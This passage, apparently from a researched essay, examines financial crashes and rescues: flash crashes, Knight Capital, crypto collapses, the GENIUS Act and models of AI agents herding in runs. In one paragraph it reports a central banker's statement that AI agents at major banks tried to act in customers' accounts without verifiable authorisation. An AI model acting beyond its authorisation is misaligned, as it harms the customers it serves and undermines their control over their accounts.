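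No big firm had to be saved, and the government spent nothing on a bailout. The SEC had the exchanges pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, and it later banned the penny offers. High-frequency firms already accounted for more than half of share trading, and Schapiro said that regulators shouldn't try to "turn the clock back" to crowded trading floors. But investors took more than $50 billion out of US share funds over the next four months, according to Financial Planning's *Flash Crash Fueling Equity Fund Withdrawals*, although Schapiro conceded that they may have had other reasons.

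### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, nearly went out of business in 2012 because a technician missed one server. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the mistake. Knight had written new code for handling small investors' orders. The technician copied it to seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order, and never retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

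When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept resending them. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion it didn't own. Its systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made things worse.

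The mistake cost Knight about $10 million a minute, Popper (2012) calculated, and more than $460 million in total. Some shares moved wildly. Wizzard Software rose to $14.76 from the previous day's close of $3.50, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Yet the S&P 500 ended the day down only 0.3%, the Daily Maverick reported, and Knight told its customers to send their orders to other firms. Schapiro credited the 2010 reforms, according to a summary of her statement by the law firm CMS (2012). The new circuit breakers had paused some of the affected shares, and exchanges had clear rules about which trades to cancel.

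Those rules gave Knight little relief. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. The following weekend, Knight asked the SEC for an exemption to avoid honouring so many of the mistaken trades, and the SEC refused, according to an Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, said he "would have liked to see more flexibility".

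By then customers and trading partners were losing confidence, and Knight Capital Group (2012) admitted that the resulting shortage of cash threatened its survival. On August 6 six financial firms invested $400 million. They received stock convertible into 73% of the company, according to the Times Colonist's *Knight given lifeline after stock glitch*, so the old shareholders bore most of the loss. Two of the rescuers, the brokers Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade, had a further reason to help, because they had been sending Knight 38% and 9%, respectively, of some of their customers' orders, as Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor* points out.

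A group of grocers might save the operator of their purchasing agents in the same way. Knight's rescuers knew how much the firm had lost, and the trading had stopped. A rescue would be harder if the grocers couldn't tell how much the operator had lost, or if the faulty software were still running.

Knight's case supports the view that governments can leave a failed automated trader to the market, at least when rivals can take its customers. It is weaker evidence for rules set in advance. The circuit breakers and cancellation rules helped limit the damage to others, but the SEC rule that had required brokers since 2010 to have controls to catch erroneous orders didn't prevent the mistake. Knight's controls were inadequate, and in 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under that rule.

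### Cancelled trades as a form of rescue

On the evening of May 6, 2010, officials from the stock exchanges agreed among themselves to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. They canceled more than 20,000 trades. No legislature voted on the decision, and nobody knew beforehand that the cutoff would be 60%.

Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2:40. If an investor's stop-loss order sold it for $15, the exchanges cancelled the sale and the investor got the share back, because $15 is 62.5% below $40. If it sold for $17, only 57.5% below, the sale stood and the investor lost $23. The cancellations helped many small investors. Regulators estimated, in a passage quoted by Themis Trading, that retail orders made up about half of the cancelled volume. But plenty of other small investors had sold at prices that didn't qualify for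 cancellation.

Cancelling trades can also hurt the people who stop a crash. A trader might buy a share at $15 and resell it at $38 a minute later, while the price is recovering. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader has to buy another share to deliver, perhaps for $40, and the expected profit of $23 becomes a loss of $2. Traders who fear this will hesitate to buy in the next panic. Market participants told the regulators this, so the SEC had the exchanges write more objective rules for cancelling trades.

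When an exchange cancels trades using its legal powers as a market supervisor, taxpayers pay nothing, so the rescue is easy to overlook. The largest recent case was the London Metal Exchange's cancellation of nickel trades. After the price more than doubled within hours to over $100,000 a tonne, the exchange cancelled about $12 billion of trades because it feared that margin calls would bankrupt several of its members. Its managers moved more money that morning than many bailouts do, without a parliamentary vote. The investment firm Elliott sued for about $456 million in lost profits, and the English courts ruled for the exchange.

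The Knight case illustrates the argument for refusing to cancel mistaken trades. If the SEC had let Knight cancel all of them, people who had traded with it in good faith would have paid for its mistake, and other firms would have had less reason to pay a second technician to check the first one's work.

### How well circuit breakers have worked

Trading halts have a mixed record. The five-second pause in 2010 is the best example of success, though the recovery may have been partly due to buyers who were about to return anyway. The New York Stock Exchange's slowdown the same afternoon failed to hold prices because other exchanges kept trading.

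The prospect of a trading halt can even speed up selling. On the afternoon of the 1987 crash, news broke that the SEC's chairman would be interested in discussing a "very temporary" halt. According to Carlson, traders reportedly rushed to sell because they feared being trapped by a closed exchange. Something similar happened in China in January 2016, when it introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that closed trading for the day after a 7% fall. The breaker shut the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended it.

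Pausing linked products separately also causes trouble. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. When some of the shares in a basket weren't trading, nobody could be sure what the fund was worth. The gap between buying and selling prices for such funds was seven times wider than over the next five trading days, according to an analysis in a comment letter to the SEC. In March 2020, by contrast, the US market-wide breaker worked as planned on four days, stopping trading for 15 minutes each time. Prices kept falling for a few days after the last halt because the bad news about the pandemic was real.

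A halt seems to work best when it is short, covers every place where people trade, and gives them time to correct a mistake. A halt wouldn't cover every site where agents buy through shops' ordinary web pages, so their orders could move elsewhere, as the orders for Accenture shares did.

### Why groceries differ from shares

The 2010 crash was unusually easy to reverse. Accenture's business was the same at 3 p.m. as at 2 p.m., so anyone who saw its shares at a penny knew the price was wrong, and people with money to spend were still watching. Trades also took three business days to settle, so when the exchanges cancelled 20,000 of them that evening, almost nobody had yet paid or delivered anything.

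A mistaken order for milk, by contrast, is hard to undo after delivery. Suppose the agents of 1,000 grocers each order 200 crates instead of 100, at $20 a crate. If someone notices before the lorries leave, cancelling the extra 100,000 crates costs very little. Once the milk is in the shops, much of the surplus will go sour, wasting up to $2 million. Cancelling the contracts at that point only determines whether the grocers or the dairies bear the loss. Meanwhile, shops in the next region may have no milk.

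A cancelled order can be hard to undo. In the spring of 2020 carmakers expected a long slump and cut their orders for computer chips. Chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics companies instead. Demand for cars came back within months, but a chip takes months to make and the carmakers had lost their place in the queue. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the industry would build 7.7 million fewer cars in 2021 as a result. People made those decisions, but AI agents that all cut orders on the same forecast could produce the same kind of shortage. The chip shortage also helped persuade Congress to pass a 2022 law with $39 billion in grants for chip factories. The grants were a subsidy rather than a rescue, but the flash crash cost taxpayers nothing comparable.

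The law may not let people easily undo a bad deal between machines either. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a crypto exchange in Singapore, led its software to accept trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them the next day. The trading firm on the other side, B2C2, sued, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled that Quoine had broken its contract. Since the programs had no knowledge of their own, the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed when writing the code, and found no sign that he had set out to exploit a mistake. A grocer whose agent agrees to an absurd price might have to pay it, unless the market has set rules in advance for when a deal is void.

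Physical trade has an advantage over share trading because goods take time to deliver. Agents can agree on a thousand bad orders in a second, but somebody still has to load the goods, and most shops have at least a day or two of stock. A market could use that time by making large or unusual orders final only after a few hours, much as the three-day wait helped the exchanges in 2010. Stablecoin payments remove part of this protection because they usually become final within seconds or minutes, after which the buyer can get the money back only if the seller agrees.

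Most failures of this kind would probably end like Knight's, with a badly damaged company, some angry trading partners and no call for public money. A government would come under pressure to intervene if something essential ran short for days, or if payments broke down as the Fed feared they might in 1987. If the company that settles agents' payments couldn't pay the dairies, suppliers might stop delivering to shops even though both were solvent. The Fed knew which bankers to call in 1987, but if an agent market's payments ran through a stablecoin issuer and several software companies, officials might first have to find out who owed money to whom.

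## Which crypto collapses drew a rescue, and why

Crypto is probably the closest thing to an agent economy so far. Programs hold money, match trades and sell borrowers' collateral without human approval, and until recently most of this happened outside banks. Governments have let nearly all of crypto's large failures happen without a rescue. The one time a public guarantee clearly protected a crypto token's users, some of the token's reserves were in an ordinary American bank. This suggests that public rescue may depend more on links to insured banks than on the size of the loss.

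### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that can also run programs. Its investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on how to spend it. In spring 2016 it raised ether worth about $150 million, 14% of all the ether in existence, from 11,000 people, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*.

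On June 17, 2016, an attacker began to drain The DAO. Investors could leave the fund by calling a "split" function, which moved their share into a new fund. The attacker called the function again from inside the first call, and so collected the same ether many times in one transaction. Vitalik Buterin, an Ethereum co-founder, explained the method that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). Suppose an investor owned 10 ether. The program sent 10, but received a second request before it had recorded the new balance of zero, so it sent another 10. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million at the time. By July the price had dropped, and AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016) put the theft at roughly $40 million.

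The DAO's rules locked the stolen ether in the new fund for about four weeks. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the same flaw to move other investors' ether out of the attacker's reach. The only full remedy was to rewrite the ledger, but Fortune (2016) reported that many people objected because a blockchain was supposed to make every transaction irreversible. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the software's development, left the choice to the community. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) called no decision "the right one". Most votes favoured a rewrite, but the voters owned only about a twentieth of all ether.

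On July 20 an update moved about 12 million ether into a contract that repaid the investors. Around 85% of miners, whose computers processed Ethereum's transactions, adopted it at once, according to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). A minority kept the old ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, which still exists.

The DAO rescue was complete and involved no state or bank. It worked because the stolen ether couldn't yet be spent and because many of the people deciding had a stake in the outcome. Such rescues did not become routine. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a piece of shared code and froze about 514,000 ether, then worth about $150 million. That was more than twice the DAO theft in dollars but about half a percent of all ether. The following April, a vote went against releasing the ether, and it stayed frozen.

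### TerraUSD and Luna

TerraUSD (UST) was a stablecoin not backed by dollars. Its value depended on a second token, Luna. Anyone could swap one UST for a dollar's worth of new Luna, or do the reverse, and the system destroyed the tokens it received. If UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for $1 of Luna and keep the two-cent difference. These purchases were supposed to push the price back up.

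The system was vulnerable because it owed a dollar's worth of Luna for each stablecoin redeemed, however many Luna coins that took. *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (2023) describes how each redemption adds Luna to the market and lowers its price, so the next redemption has to create even more.

Suppose there are 100 UST, worth $100 in total, and 100 Luna, worth $2 each. The $200 of Luna looks like ample cover for the UST. Then frightened holders redeem 20 UST at a time and sell the Luna they get. After each round, investors halve the total they will pay for all existing Luna.

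| Round | Luna price at the start | New Luna for 20 UST | Total Luna | Value of all Luna afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 10 | 110 | $100 |
| 2 | $0.91 | 22 | 132 | $50 |
| 3 | $0.38 | 53 | 185 | $25 |
| 4 | $0.14 | 148 | 333 | $12.50 |
| 5 | $0.04 | 532 | 865 | |

The last group gets 532 of the 865 Luna coins, or about 62% of a total supply worth $12.50. That comes to $7.69 for 20 UST, or 38 cents each, if the price doesn't fall again. If investors had kept valuing the total Luna supply at $200, the same five rounds would have created only 61 coins, and everyone could have got out at close to a dollar per UST. But much of the demand for Luna came from people's faith in UST, so Luna lost value when UST holders needed it to back their coins.

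The collapse of the stablecoin UST and its sister token Luna took about a week. UST slipped to 99 cents on May 8, 2022, and by May 12 Luna had lost almost 99% of its value, according to *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024). A foundation set up to defend UST spent more than $3 billion in bitcoin to support it, while UST's program created trillions of Luna, but UST still fell to 13 cents (*Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* (2022)). *Defending the Peg* (2026) puts the total losses at over $40 billion, more than 600 times the DAO theft.

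No government rescued Terra. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told Congress the week it collapsed that stablecoins weren't yet big enough to be a real threat to financial stability. Terra's backers started a new blockchain and gave the victims tokens on it, which soon lost most of their value. The old Luna still trades for a tiny fraction of a cent. It survives because it costs very little to keep going. This isn't entrenchment, because hardly anyone would suffer if it vanished.

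### FTX

Luna's fall helped ruin a large hedge fund and then several companies that had lent to it. That summer Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, offered emergency credit to two of those lenders, Voyager and BlockFi. The press compared him to J. P. Morgan, the banker who organised a private rescue of Wall Street in 1907. But FTX had been letting its sister trading firm, Alameda, spend customers' deposits.

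In November 2022, a leaked balance sheet raised doubts about Alameda. Customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion from FTX in three days, and it soon halted withdrawals. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 with roughly $8 billion of customer money missing. Because it was insolvent, it could no longer act as a private lender of last resort. Voyager was already bankrupt by then, and BlockFi followed within weeks.

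FTX's customers got no public money, but most eventually received about 119% of what the court said they were owed. The court had valued their claims at November 2022 prices, so somebody with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim for about $16,900 and received about $20,000. When the first payments went out in February 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $90,000. Customers were lucky that some of FTX's investments had done very well, including a stake in Anthropic that sold for about $1.3 billion. Lawyers and other professionals took around $1 billion in fees, according to the law professor Adam Levitin in Credit Slips' *Sorry to Break It to You Geniuses* (2025).

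Public support reached one of FTX's banks, Silvergate, a small Californian bank that held deposits for much of the crypto industry. Its crypto customers withdrew about $8 billion in the last three months of 2022. Silvergate met the withdrawals partly by borrowing $4.3 billion from a Federal Home Loan Bank, part of a government-sponsored system that lends to banks against collateral. In March 2023 Silvergate announced that it would close, and it repaid its depositors in full. The repayment didn't help FTX's customers, because their money had been spent and wasn't at Silvergate.

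### USDC and Silicon Valley Bank

At the start of that same month, USDC was considered a respectable stablecoin. Its issuer, Circle, held enough cash and short-term US government debt to match the tokens. But $3.3 billion of the cash, about 8% of the reserves, was at Silicon Valley Bank. Regulators closed the bank on Friday, March 10, after depositors had withdrawn over $40 billion in a single day. Most of Circle's deposit was above the insurance limit. Federal Reserve economists Du, Sonawane and Watsky reconstructed the following weekend almost hour by hour in *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (2025).

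Redemptions rose as soon as the bank closed and peaked shortly before 10 p.m., when Circle admitted that it couldn't get its money out. Circle then largely stopped redeeming tokens until the banks reopened on Monday. Closing a bank stops the run on it, but holders of a stablecoin can still sell it on exchanges, and USDC fell to 86 cents. Each token would still have had about 92 cents behind it if Circle had lost the entire $3.3 billion, so people who sold at the bottom gave up at least about six cents per token to get out immediately.

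The panic spread to other stablecoins through automated swaps. Dai, a stablecoin backed by crypto loans and other tokens, had a program that swapped one USDC for one Dai, up to 950 million a day, to keep Dai at a dollar. The program, which Du and colleagues say "worked as expected, just not as intended", kept accepting USDC at full price when few others would. Traders unloaded about $1 billion of USDC on it on each of two days, and Dai's price fell along with USDC's. Similar swaps spread the trouble to two smaller coins, USDP and GUSD, although neither had direct exposure to Silicon Valley Bank. USDP fell to 91 cents.

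The people who governed Dai saw the problem on Saturday morning and approved a lower limit in just over two hours. But their rules required a 48-hour delay, and the crisis had mostly passed by the time the change took effect on Monday.

USDC recovered because the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced on Sunday evening that they would protect all of the failed bank's depositors, insured or not. It rose sharply that night and was back at a dollar once redemptions restarted. The officials were trying to stop runs on other banks and help thousands of companies pay their staff, not to save a stablecoin, though USDC's issuer, Circle, was the bank's largest depositor.

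USDC might not have recovered without public intervention. Circle had promised to cover any shortfall, but its owners' capital at the end of that year was only $340 million, about a tenth of what was stuck. Coinbase, which shares in USDC's profits, had offered Circle an immediate credit line, according to Fortune's *Coinbase offered $3B backstop to Circle in bid to stabilize USDC* (2023). That might have been enough if the run had stayed small. Du and her coauthors think that without public intervention, the pressure could well have grown and forced Circle to dump government debt during a banking crisis. Even with the guarantee, Circle's cash at US financial institutions fell from $11.5 billion to $3.7 billion that month.

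The guarantee protected USDC's holders, but many left anyway, and by the end of 2023 the amount in circulation had fallen by more than 40%. It has since grown well past its previous level.

### October 10, 2025

The fifth case is closer to the flash crashes in shares. On October 10, 2025, President Trump announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods, and crypto prices plunged. Within 24 hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). That figure includes the borrowed money, so the traders' own losses were much smaller. A narrower count, in *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), found $1.05 billion of closed bets on rising prices, about eight times the previous day's amount.

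Exchanges have a procedure for this that needs no outside money. Suppose a coin costs $100, and one trader puts up $10 to bet that it will rise while another bets that it will fall. The exchange should close the first trader's bet before the price reaches $90, where the $10 would be gone. But if the price drops straight to $85, the second trader is owed $15, and the first had only $10. The exchange's insurance fund would normally pay the other $5. If the fund is empty, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which means it closes the second trader's bet as though the price were $90 and pays out only $10.

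Insurance funds ran out on October 10, and several exchanges used autodeleveraging at the same time. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) calls this the largest episode of the procedure so far. One exchange, Hyperliquid, closed about $2 billion of positions, mostly within a five-minute window (*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026)).

The method keeps the exchange solvent at the expense of traders who did nothing wrong. Some of them had bet on a fall only to protect coins they owned. If the second trader in the example had done this, closing the bet would remove the protection in the middle of a crash. If the coin then fell to $70, the trader would have lost $30 on it and gained only $10 from the bet.

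No government intervened, but the biggest exchange, Binance, compensated some of its customers. Several tokens that people had used as collateral had fallen much further on Binance than elsewhere. One, USDe, dropped to about 65 cents there while trading near a dollar on other markets. Binance paid about $283 million to people who lost money because of these prices. It then announced another $400 million in vouchers and loans, while denying any legal liability.

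Customers seem to notice how an exchange behaves in a crash. *Autodeleveraging* reports that Hyperliquid lost nearly half of its open positions after the crash, while Binance and a smaller rival, Lighter, returned to their earlier levels. It is hard to know how much of this difference was due to compensation.

### Testing the bank hypothesis

| Failure | Rough size | Link to insured banks | Who got money back | Afterwards |
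|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO | $60 million stolen | None | Investors, from a rewritten ledger | Fund closed, Ethereum grew |
| TerraUSD and Luna | Over $40 billion lost | Slight | Hardly anyone | Tokens nearly worthless |
| FTX | $8 billion missing | Deposits at Silvergate and others | Customers, at 2022 prices | Exchange closed |
| USDC | $3.3 billion out of reach | Reserves in a failed bank | Everyone who held on | Shrank, then outgrew its old size |
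| October 2025 | $19 billion of bets closed | Slight | Some Binance customers | Most trading recovered |

The only public guarantee went to Circle, the case with the closest tie to a bank, as the hypothesis predicts. Size does not explain this outcome. Terra lost at least 12 times as much as Circle had at risk, and much of that money belonged to ordinary savers, but it received no guarantee.

This is weak evidence. A government picking one of the five at random would choose the one with the closest bank tie a fifth of the time. USDC also differed from the others in several ways that could explain the result equally well. It was basically sound, and its trouble came from someone else's mistake. The cases are also not independent. Terra's fall contributed to FTX's, which drained deposits from Silvergate, and Silvergate's closing added to the anxiety that brought down Silicon Valley Bank two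 days later.

FTX had plenty of bank accounts, but they didn't help its customers, so the hypothesis needs tightening. Rescue seems to depend on whether users' money is held in an institution that the state already protects. If it is, rescuing the bank also rescues the users, whether or not anyone intends it.

Private rescuers also seem to help when a collapse would otherwise hurt them. Ether's owners saved a fund that held 14% of all ether, but later refused to help when a failure affected half a percent of it. Binance compensated people for faults in its own market. A collapse most reliably hurts a government through the banks, but one that emptied food shops would hurt it even if no bank were involved. None of these five cases involved anything people need every day.

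A better test would be a run on Tether, the largest stablecoin. At the end of 2025, nearly 24% of its reserves were in assets such as corporate bonds, gold, bitcoin and loans, according to *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026), published in the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics. If the US government rescued Tether's holders when no bank was in danger, the hypothesis would look wrong.

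### What the GENIUS Act changes

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law for stablecoins. It takes effect on January 18, 2027, along with a rule for issuers from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026)).

A design like Terra's can't qualify under the GENIUS Act, because issuers must hold reserves worth at least as much as their tokens, in assets such as cash, bank deposits, balances at the Federal Reserve and Treasury debt maturing within 93 days (Morgan Lewis, *OCC's GENIUS Act Proposal*, 2026). Under the OCC's final rule, they must also redeem tokens within two business days and tell the OCC within 24 hours if redemption requests exceed 10% of the amount outstanding (Gayed, *The OCC Left One Door Open on Stablecoin Yield*, 2026). The OCC dropped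 a proposed option to extend redemptions to seven days. The shorter deadline is good for holders, but it gives an issuer in a run less time to sell assets before it needs help.

The law rules out an official guarantee for stablecoins. An FDIC spokesperson stressed in American Banker's *FDIC proposes GENIUS regime, AML rollback and final debanking rule* that they have no federal insurance or government backing. The FDIC (2026) has also proposed that insurance on an issuer's bank deposits shouldn't pass through to its token holders. Under that proposal, if a million people owned tokens backed by a deposit at one bank, the insurance would cover only the issuer, up to a total of $250,000.

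Holders have no guarantee, but they get priority if the issuer goes bankrupt. The law firm Cadwalader gives the plain reading, which is that their claims come ahead of all other unsecured claims, including lawyers' fees. The court is supposed to try to order payments within 14 days of a hearing.

Levitin thinks this will fail badly. He argues that holders will in practice be paid fifth, after lenders with a claim on specific reserves, whoever lends the company money to get through bankruptcy, the lawyers and accountants, and any bank that can deduct what the issuer owes it. Suppose an issuer has $1 billion of tokens outstanding and $980 million of reserves. If those four groups took $130 million, holders would get 85 cents on the dollar, perhaps after months or years.

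In the comments below Levitin's article, the lawyer Alexandra Steinberg Barrage objected that the act excludes the reserves from the bankrupt company's property, so general creditors can't claim them. Levitin conceded that the text supports this reading, but replied that the same section freezes the reserves and leaves no obvious way to pay anyone to distribute them. Alt, Goldstein and Haggerty (2025), in *A little short of GENIUS*, also conclude that holders can still lose money, though they think Congress could fix the gaps fairly simply.

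For an agent market, the delay may do more harm than the loss. A dairy that agents pay in stablecoins could survive getting 85 cents on the dollar once, but it might not survive having a month's income frozen until a judge worked out what Congress meant. If Levitin is right, Congress promised an orderly closure but the law doesn't provide one, and officials could have no workable alternative to a rescue, as happened with Continental Illinois.

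### Whether the next failure would get one

Stablecoins are now worth about $308 billion, 30% more than in April 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics. Agents still account for a trivial part of their use, so for the foreseeable future a decision to rescue USDC would depend on its other users and affect agents only incidentally.

USDC's ties to banks have become closer in one sense since 2023. Circle moved its deposits from a mix of large and small banks to the very largest, which soon held more than 90% of its cash. Its main reserve fund also shifted into repos, which are very short loans secured by government debt. By the end of 2025, 77% of those repos went through the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, and the borrowers at the other end were often hedge funds. These figures suggest that nearly half of USDC's reserves go through this one clearinghouse, which is among the designated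 companies that the Federal Reserve can lend to in an emergency.

Circle may simply have been prudent. After nearly suffering a serious loss at a mid-sized bank, it moved its money to safer places and held assets with shorter maturities. But the safest places are also the ones governments are least likely to abandon, so a company trying to avoid risk would make many of the same moves as one seeking government protection.

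The proposed rules could push other issuers the same way. The OCC proposed that large issuers keep a minimum share of reserves in insured deposits, up to a dollar cap, according to Orrick's *OCC Proposes Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act* (2026). It also proposed a limit of 40% of reserves at any one institution, at least for issuers that wanted to be certain they were complying (Dechert's *GENIUS Act*). Spreading reserves across banks makes it less likely that one bank's failure will cause a stablecoin to collapse, but it also gives more banks a large depositor that may have to withdraw everything at once.

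The public may also come to have more money at stake. The act bans issuers from paying interest, but the OCC declined to presume that rewards paid by a partner, such as an exchange, break the ban. Gayed reports that community banks say such rewards could reduce their lending by at least $850 billion as savers move their money, while White House economists estimated that banning them would add only $2.1 billion to lending. If the banks are even partly right, many more voters will have savings in stablecoins when the next one gets into trouble.

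Central banks disagree about how much help to offer in advance. In November 2025 the Bank of England proposed that issuers of widely used sterling stablecoins keep 40% of their reserves with it, and said it was considering emergency loans for them. Such loans could let an issuer meet a run without having to sell government debt in a falling market. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller suggested in October 2025 giving payment companies limited accounts at the Fed, with no right to borrow. This would let an issuer keep cash somewhere that can't fail, but it wouldn't help if the rest of its reserves were hard to sell.

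Jean Tirole, who co-developed the model of collective moral hazard, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that he worried governments could come under pressure to bail out stablecoin holders who had thought their money was safe. Levitin concludes more broadly that nobody can recreate bank money without state backing. Money market funds also had no government guarantee until they received one in 2008.

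Closer ties probably do make a rescue more likely, but mainly when the trouble starts in a bank, as in 2023, or when an issuer sells enough government debt to disrupt that market. The risk to the debt market is still modest. If holders redeemed a tenth of all stablecoins, issuers would have to find about $31 billion, compared with more than $6 trillion of Treasury bills in circulation. A fraud like FTX is different because there may be no reserves left to lend against, so officials would have to replace the missing money outright.

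Closer ties to banks would do little to make a rescue likely for an operator that only rents out purchasing agents. A deposit guarantee might protect a few weeks' cash in its bank account, but the government would need some other reason to save the company.

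## Whether AI agents would fail together, and faster than authorities can act

An agent operator with no ties to a bank is most likely to be rescued if its rivals fail at the same time, because no one would be left to serve its customers. An agent market could also collapse before officials had called a meeting, which would add to the pressure for a rescue. Economists have built models in which AI agents all pull out at the same time, and central bankers have warned that real agents might do the same. So far, though, agents do little unsupervised trading in financial markets.

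### What officials have seen so far

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could make prices more volatile in a crisis if they react alike to the same trigger (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She added that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that cyberattacks were her more immediate concern.

Seers (2026) reported that the speech was a change of tone, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In April the Bank had denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was testing for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank is now working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

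EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) covers Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr's November 16 speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Barr said that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in the same way, but that generative AI wasn't yet widely used for autonomous trading. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, also thinks most current uses of AI involve limited autonomy, but she sees agents starting to gain more discretion over trading strategies, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

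Barr said major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation, or without confirmation that the action matched the customer's instructions. This is a worrying security lapse, but it concerns individual accounts and is far from a market collapse. Breeden cited no market that AI agents have broken in her speech. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), the entry on her warning in an OECD monitor of AI incidents, treats the harm as something that could plausibly happen in the future.

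### Why a faster exit makes a run more likely

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised May 2025) makes the theoretical case for worrying about speed. In its model, some traders are human and the rest are AI agents. When a shock hits, each trader decides whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. The market collapses if the share of traders who get out reaches θ, the market's resilience.

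A trader who runs gets nothing, while one who stays pays c and earns b only if the market survives. Each trader has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the market's strength, θ, so nobody can be sure what the others will do. A trader who is exactly undecided considers any share of runners from 0 to 100% equally likely, so the market's chance of survival is θ. Staying is then worth θb − c on average, which is zero when θ equals c/b, so markets weaker than c/b collapse and stronger ones survive.

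Speed enters the model through the chance of getting out. An AI agent that runs always succeeds, while a human succeeds only with probability p. If AI agents make up a share µ of the traders, the market collapses when its resilience is below

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ]

Suppose staying in a market costs 1, the market pays 2 if it survives, and humans who run get out 60% of the time. If all the traders are human, markets with a resilience below 0.30 collapse. That threshold rises to 0.40 if half the traders are AI agents, and to 0.50 if all of them are. The threshold is lower with humans because some of them don't get out in time. Agents who run are more likely to get out, which drains the market further and gives everyone else more reason to run early.

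The formula doesn't depend on how intelligent the agents are, so humans who could always get out would have the same effect. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew over $40 billion in a day without AI agents.

If agents can estimate θ more precisely, the threshold stays the same, but fewer agents run needlessly from a sound market and almost all of them run from a weak one. When agents rely heavily on the same public signal, however, the model can have more than one stable outcome, so the same market may survive or collapse depending on what everyone expects.

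Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably calm markets on ordinary days and make rare crises worse. They think a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. This speedup is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their equations, because each trader in the model makes only one decision and the model doesn't include elapsed time.

They also expect agents to be least reliable when it matters most. Firms will trust agents with bigger decisions after seeing them do well at small ones, but each financial crisis differs from the earlier crises in the training data.

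### An experiment with AI investors

A European Central Bank working paper had AI programs play a similar game. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, set up a fund with 50 investors who owned one share each. Thirty of them could either redeem their share for $1 immediately or stay. The fund had to sell $1.25 of assets for every dollar it paid out, so each redemption hurt the people who stayed. If W investors redeemed, each of the others received

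(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ now measures the strength of the fund's investments.

When θ is 0.6, an investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly $1 if 20 others redeem, and about 79 cents if all 29 others do. The right choice therefore depends on what the others will do, as it does for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Everyone should redeem below that range and stay above it.

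One group of agents used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning already common in algorithmic trading. Each agent kept estimates of what redeeming and staying would pay, usually chose the option with the higher estimate and occasionally experimented. The agents played 500,000 times in each of 25 training runs. In the basic game, they learned to move together, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

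The researchers then added a risk of default by having the fund pay its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This left the average payoff unchanged, so in theory it shouldn't matter to investors who care only about averages. But the Q-learning agents now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying was better whatever the others did.

Anand and colleagues explain this with the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Each new result counts for 10% of an agent's estimate. At a θ of 0.8, staying is worth $1.60 on average if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row would lower an estimate of $1.60 to $0.94, less than the certain $1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but it is likely to happen at some point in half a million games.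 After that the agent hardly ever stays, so it has little chance to correct its estimate.

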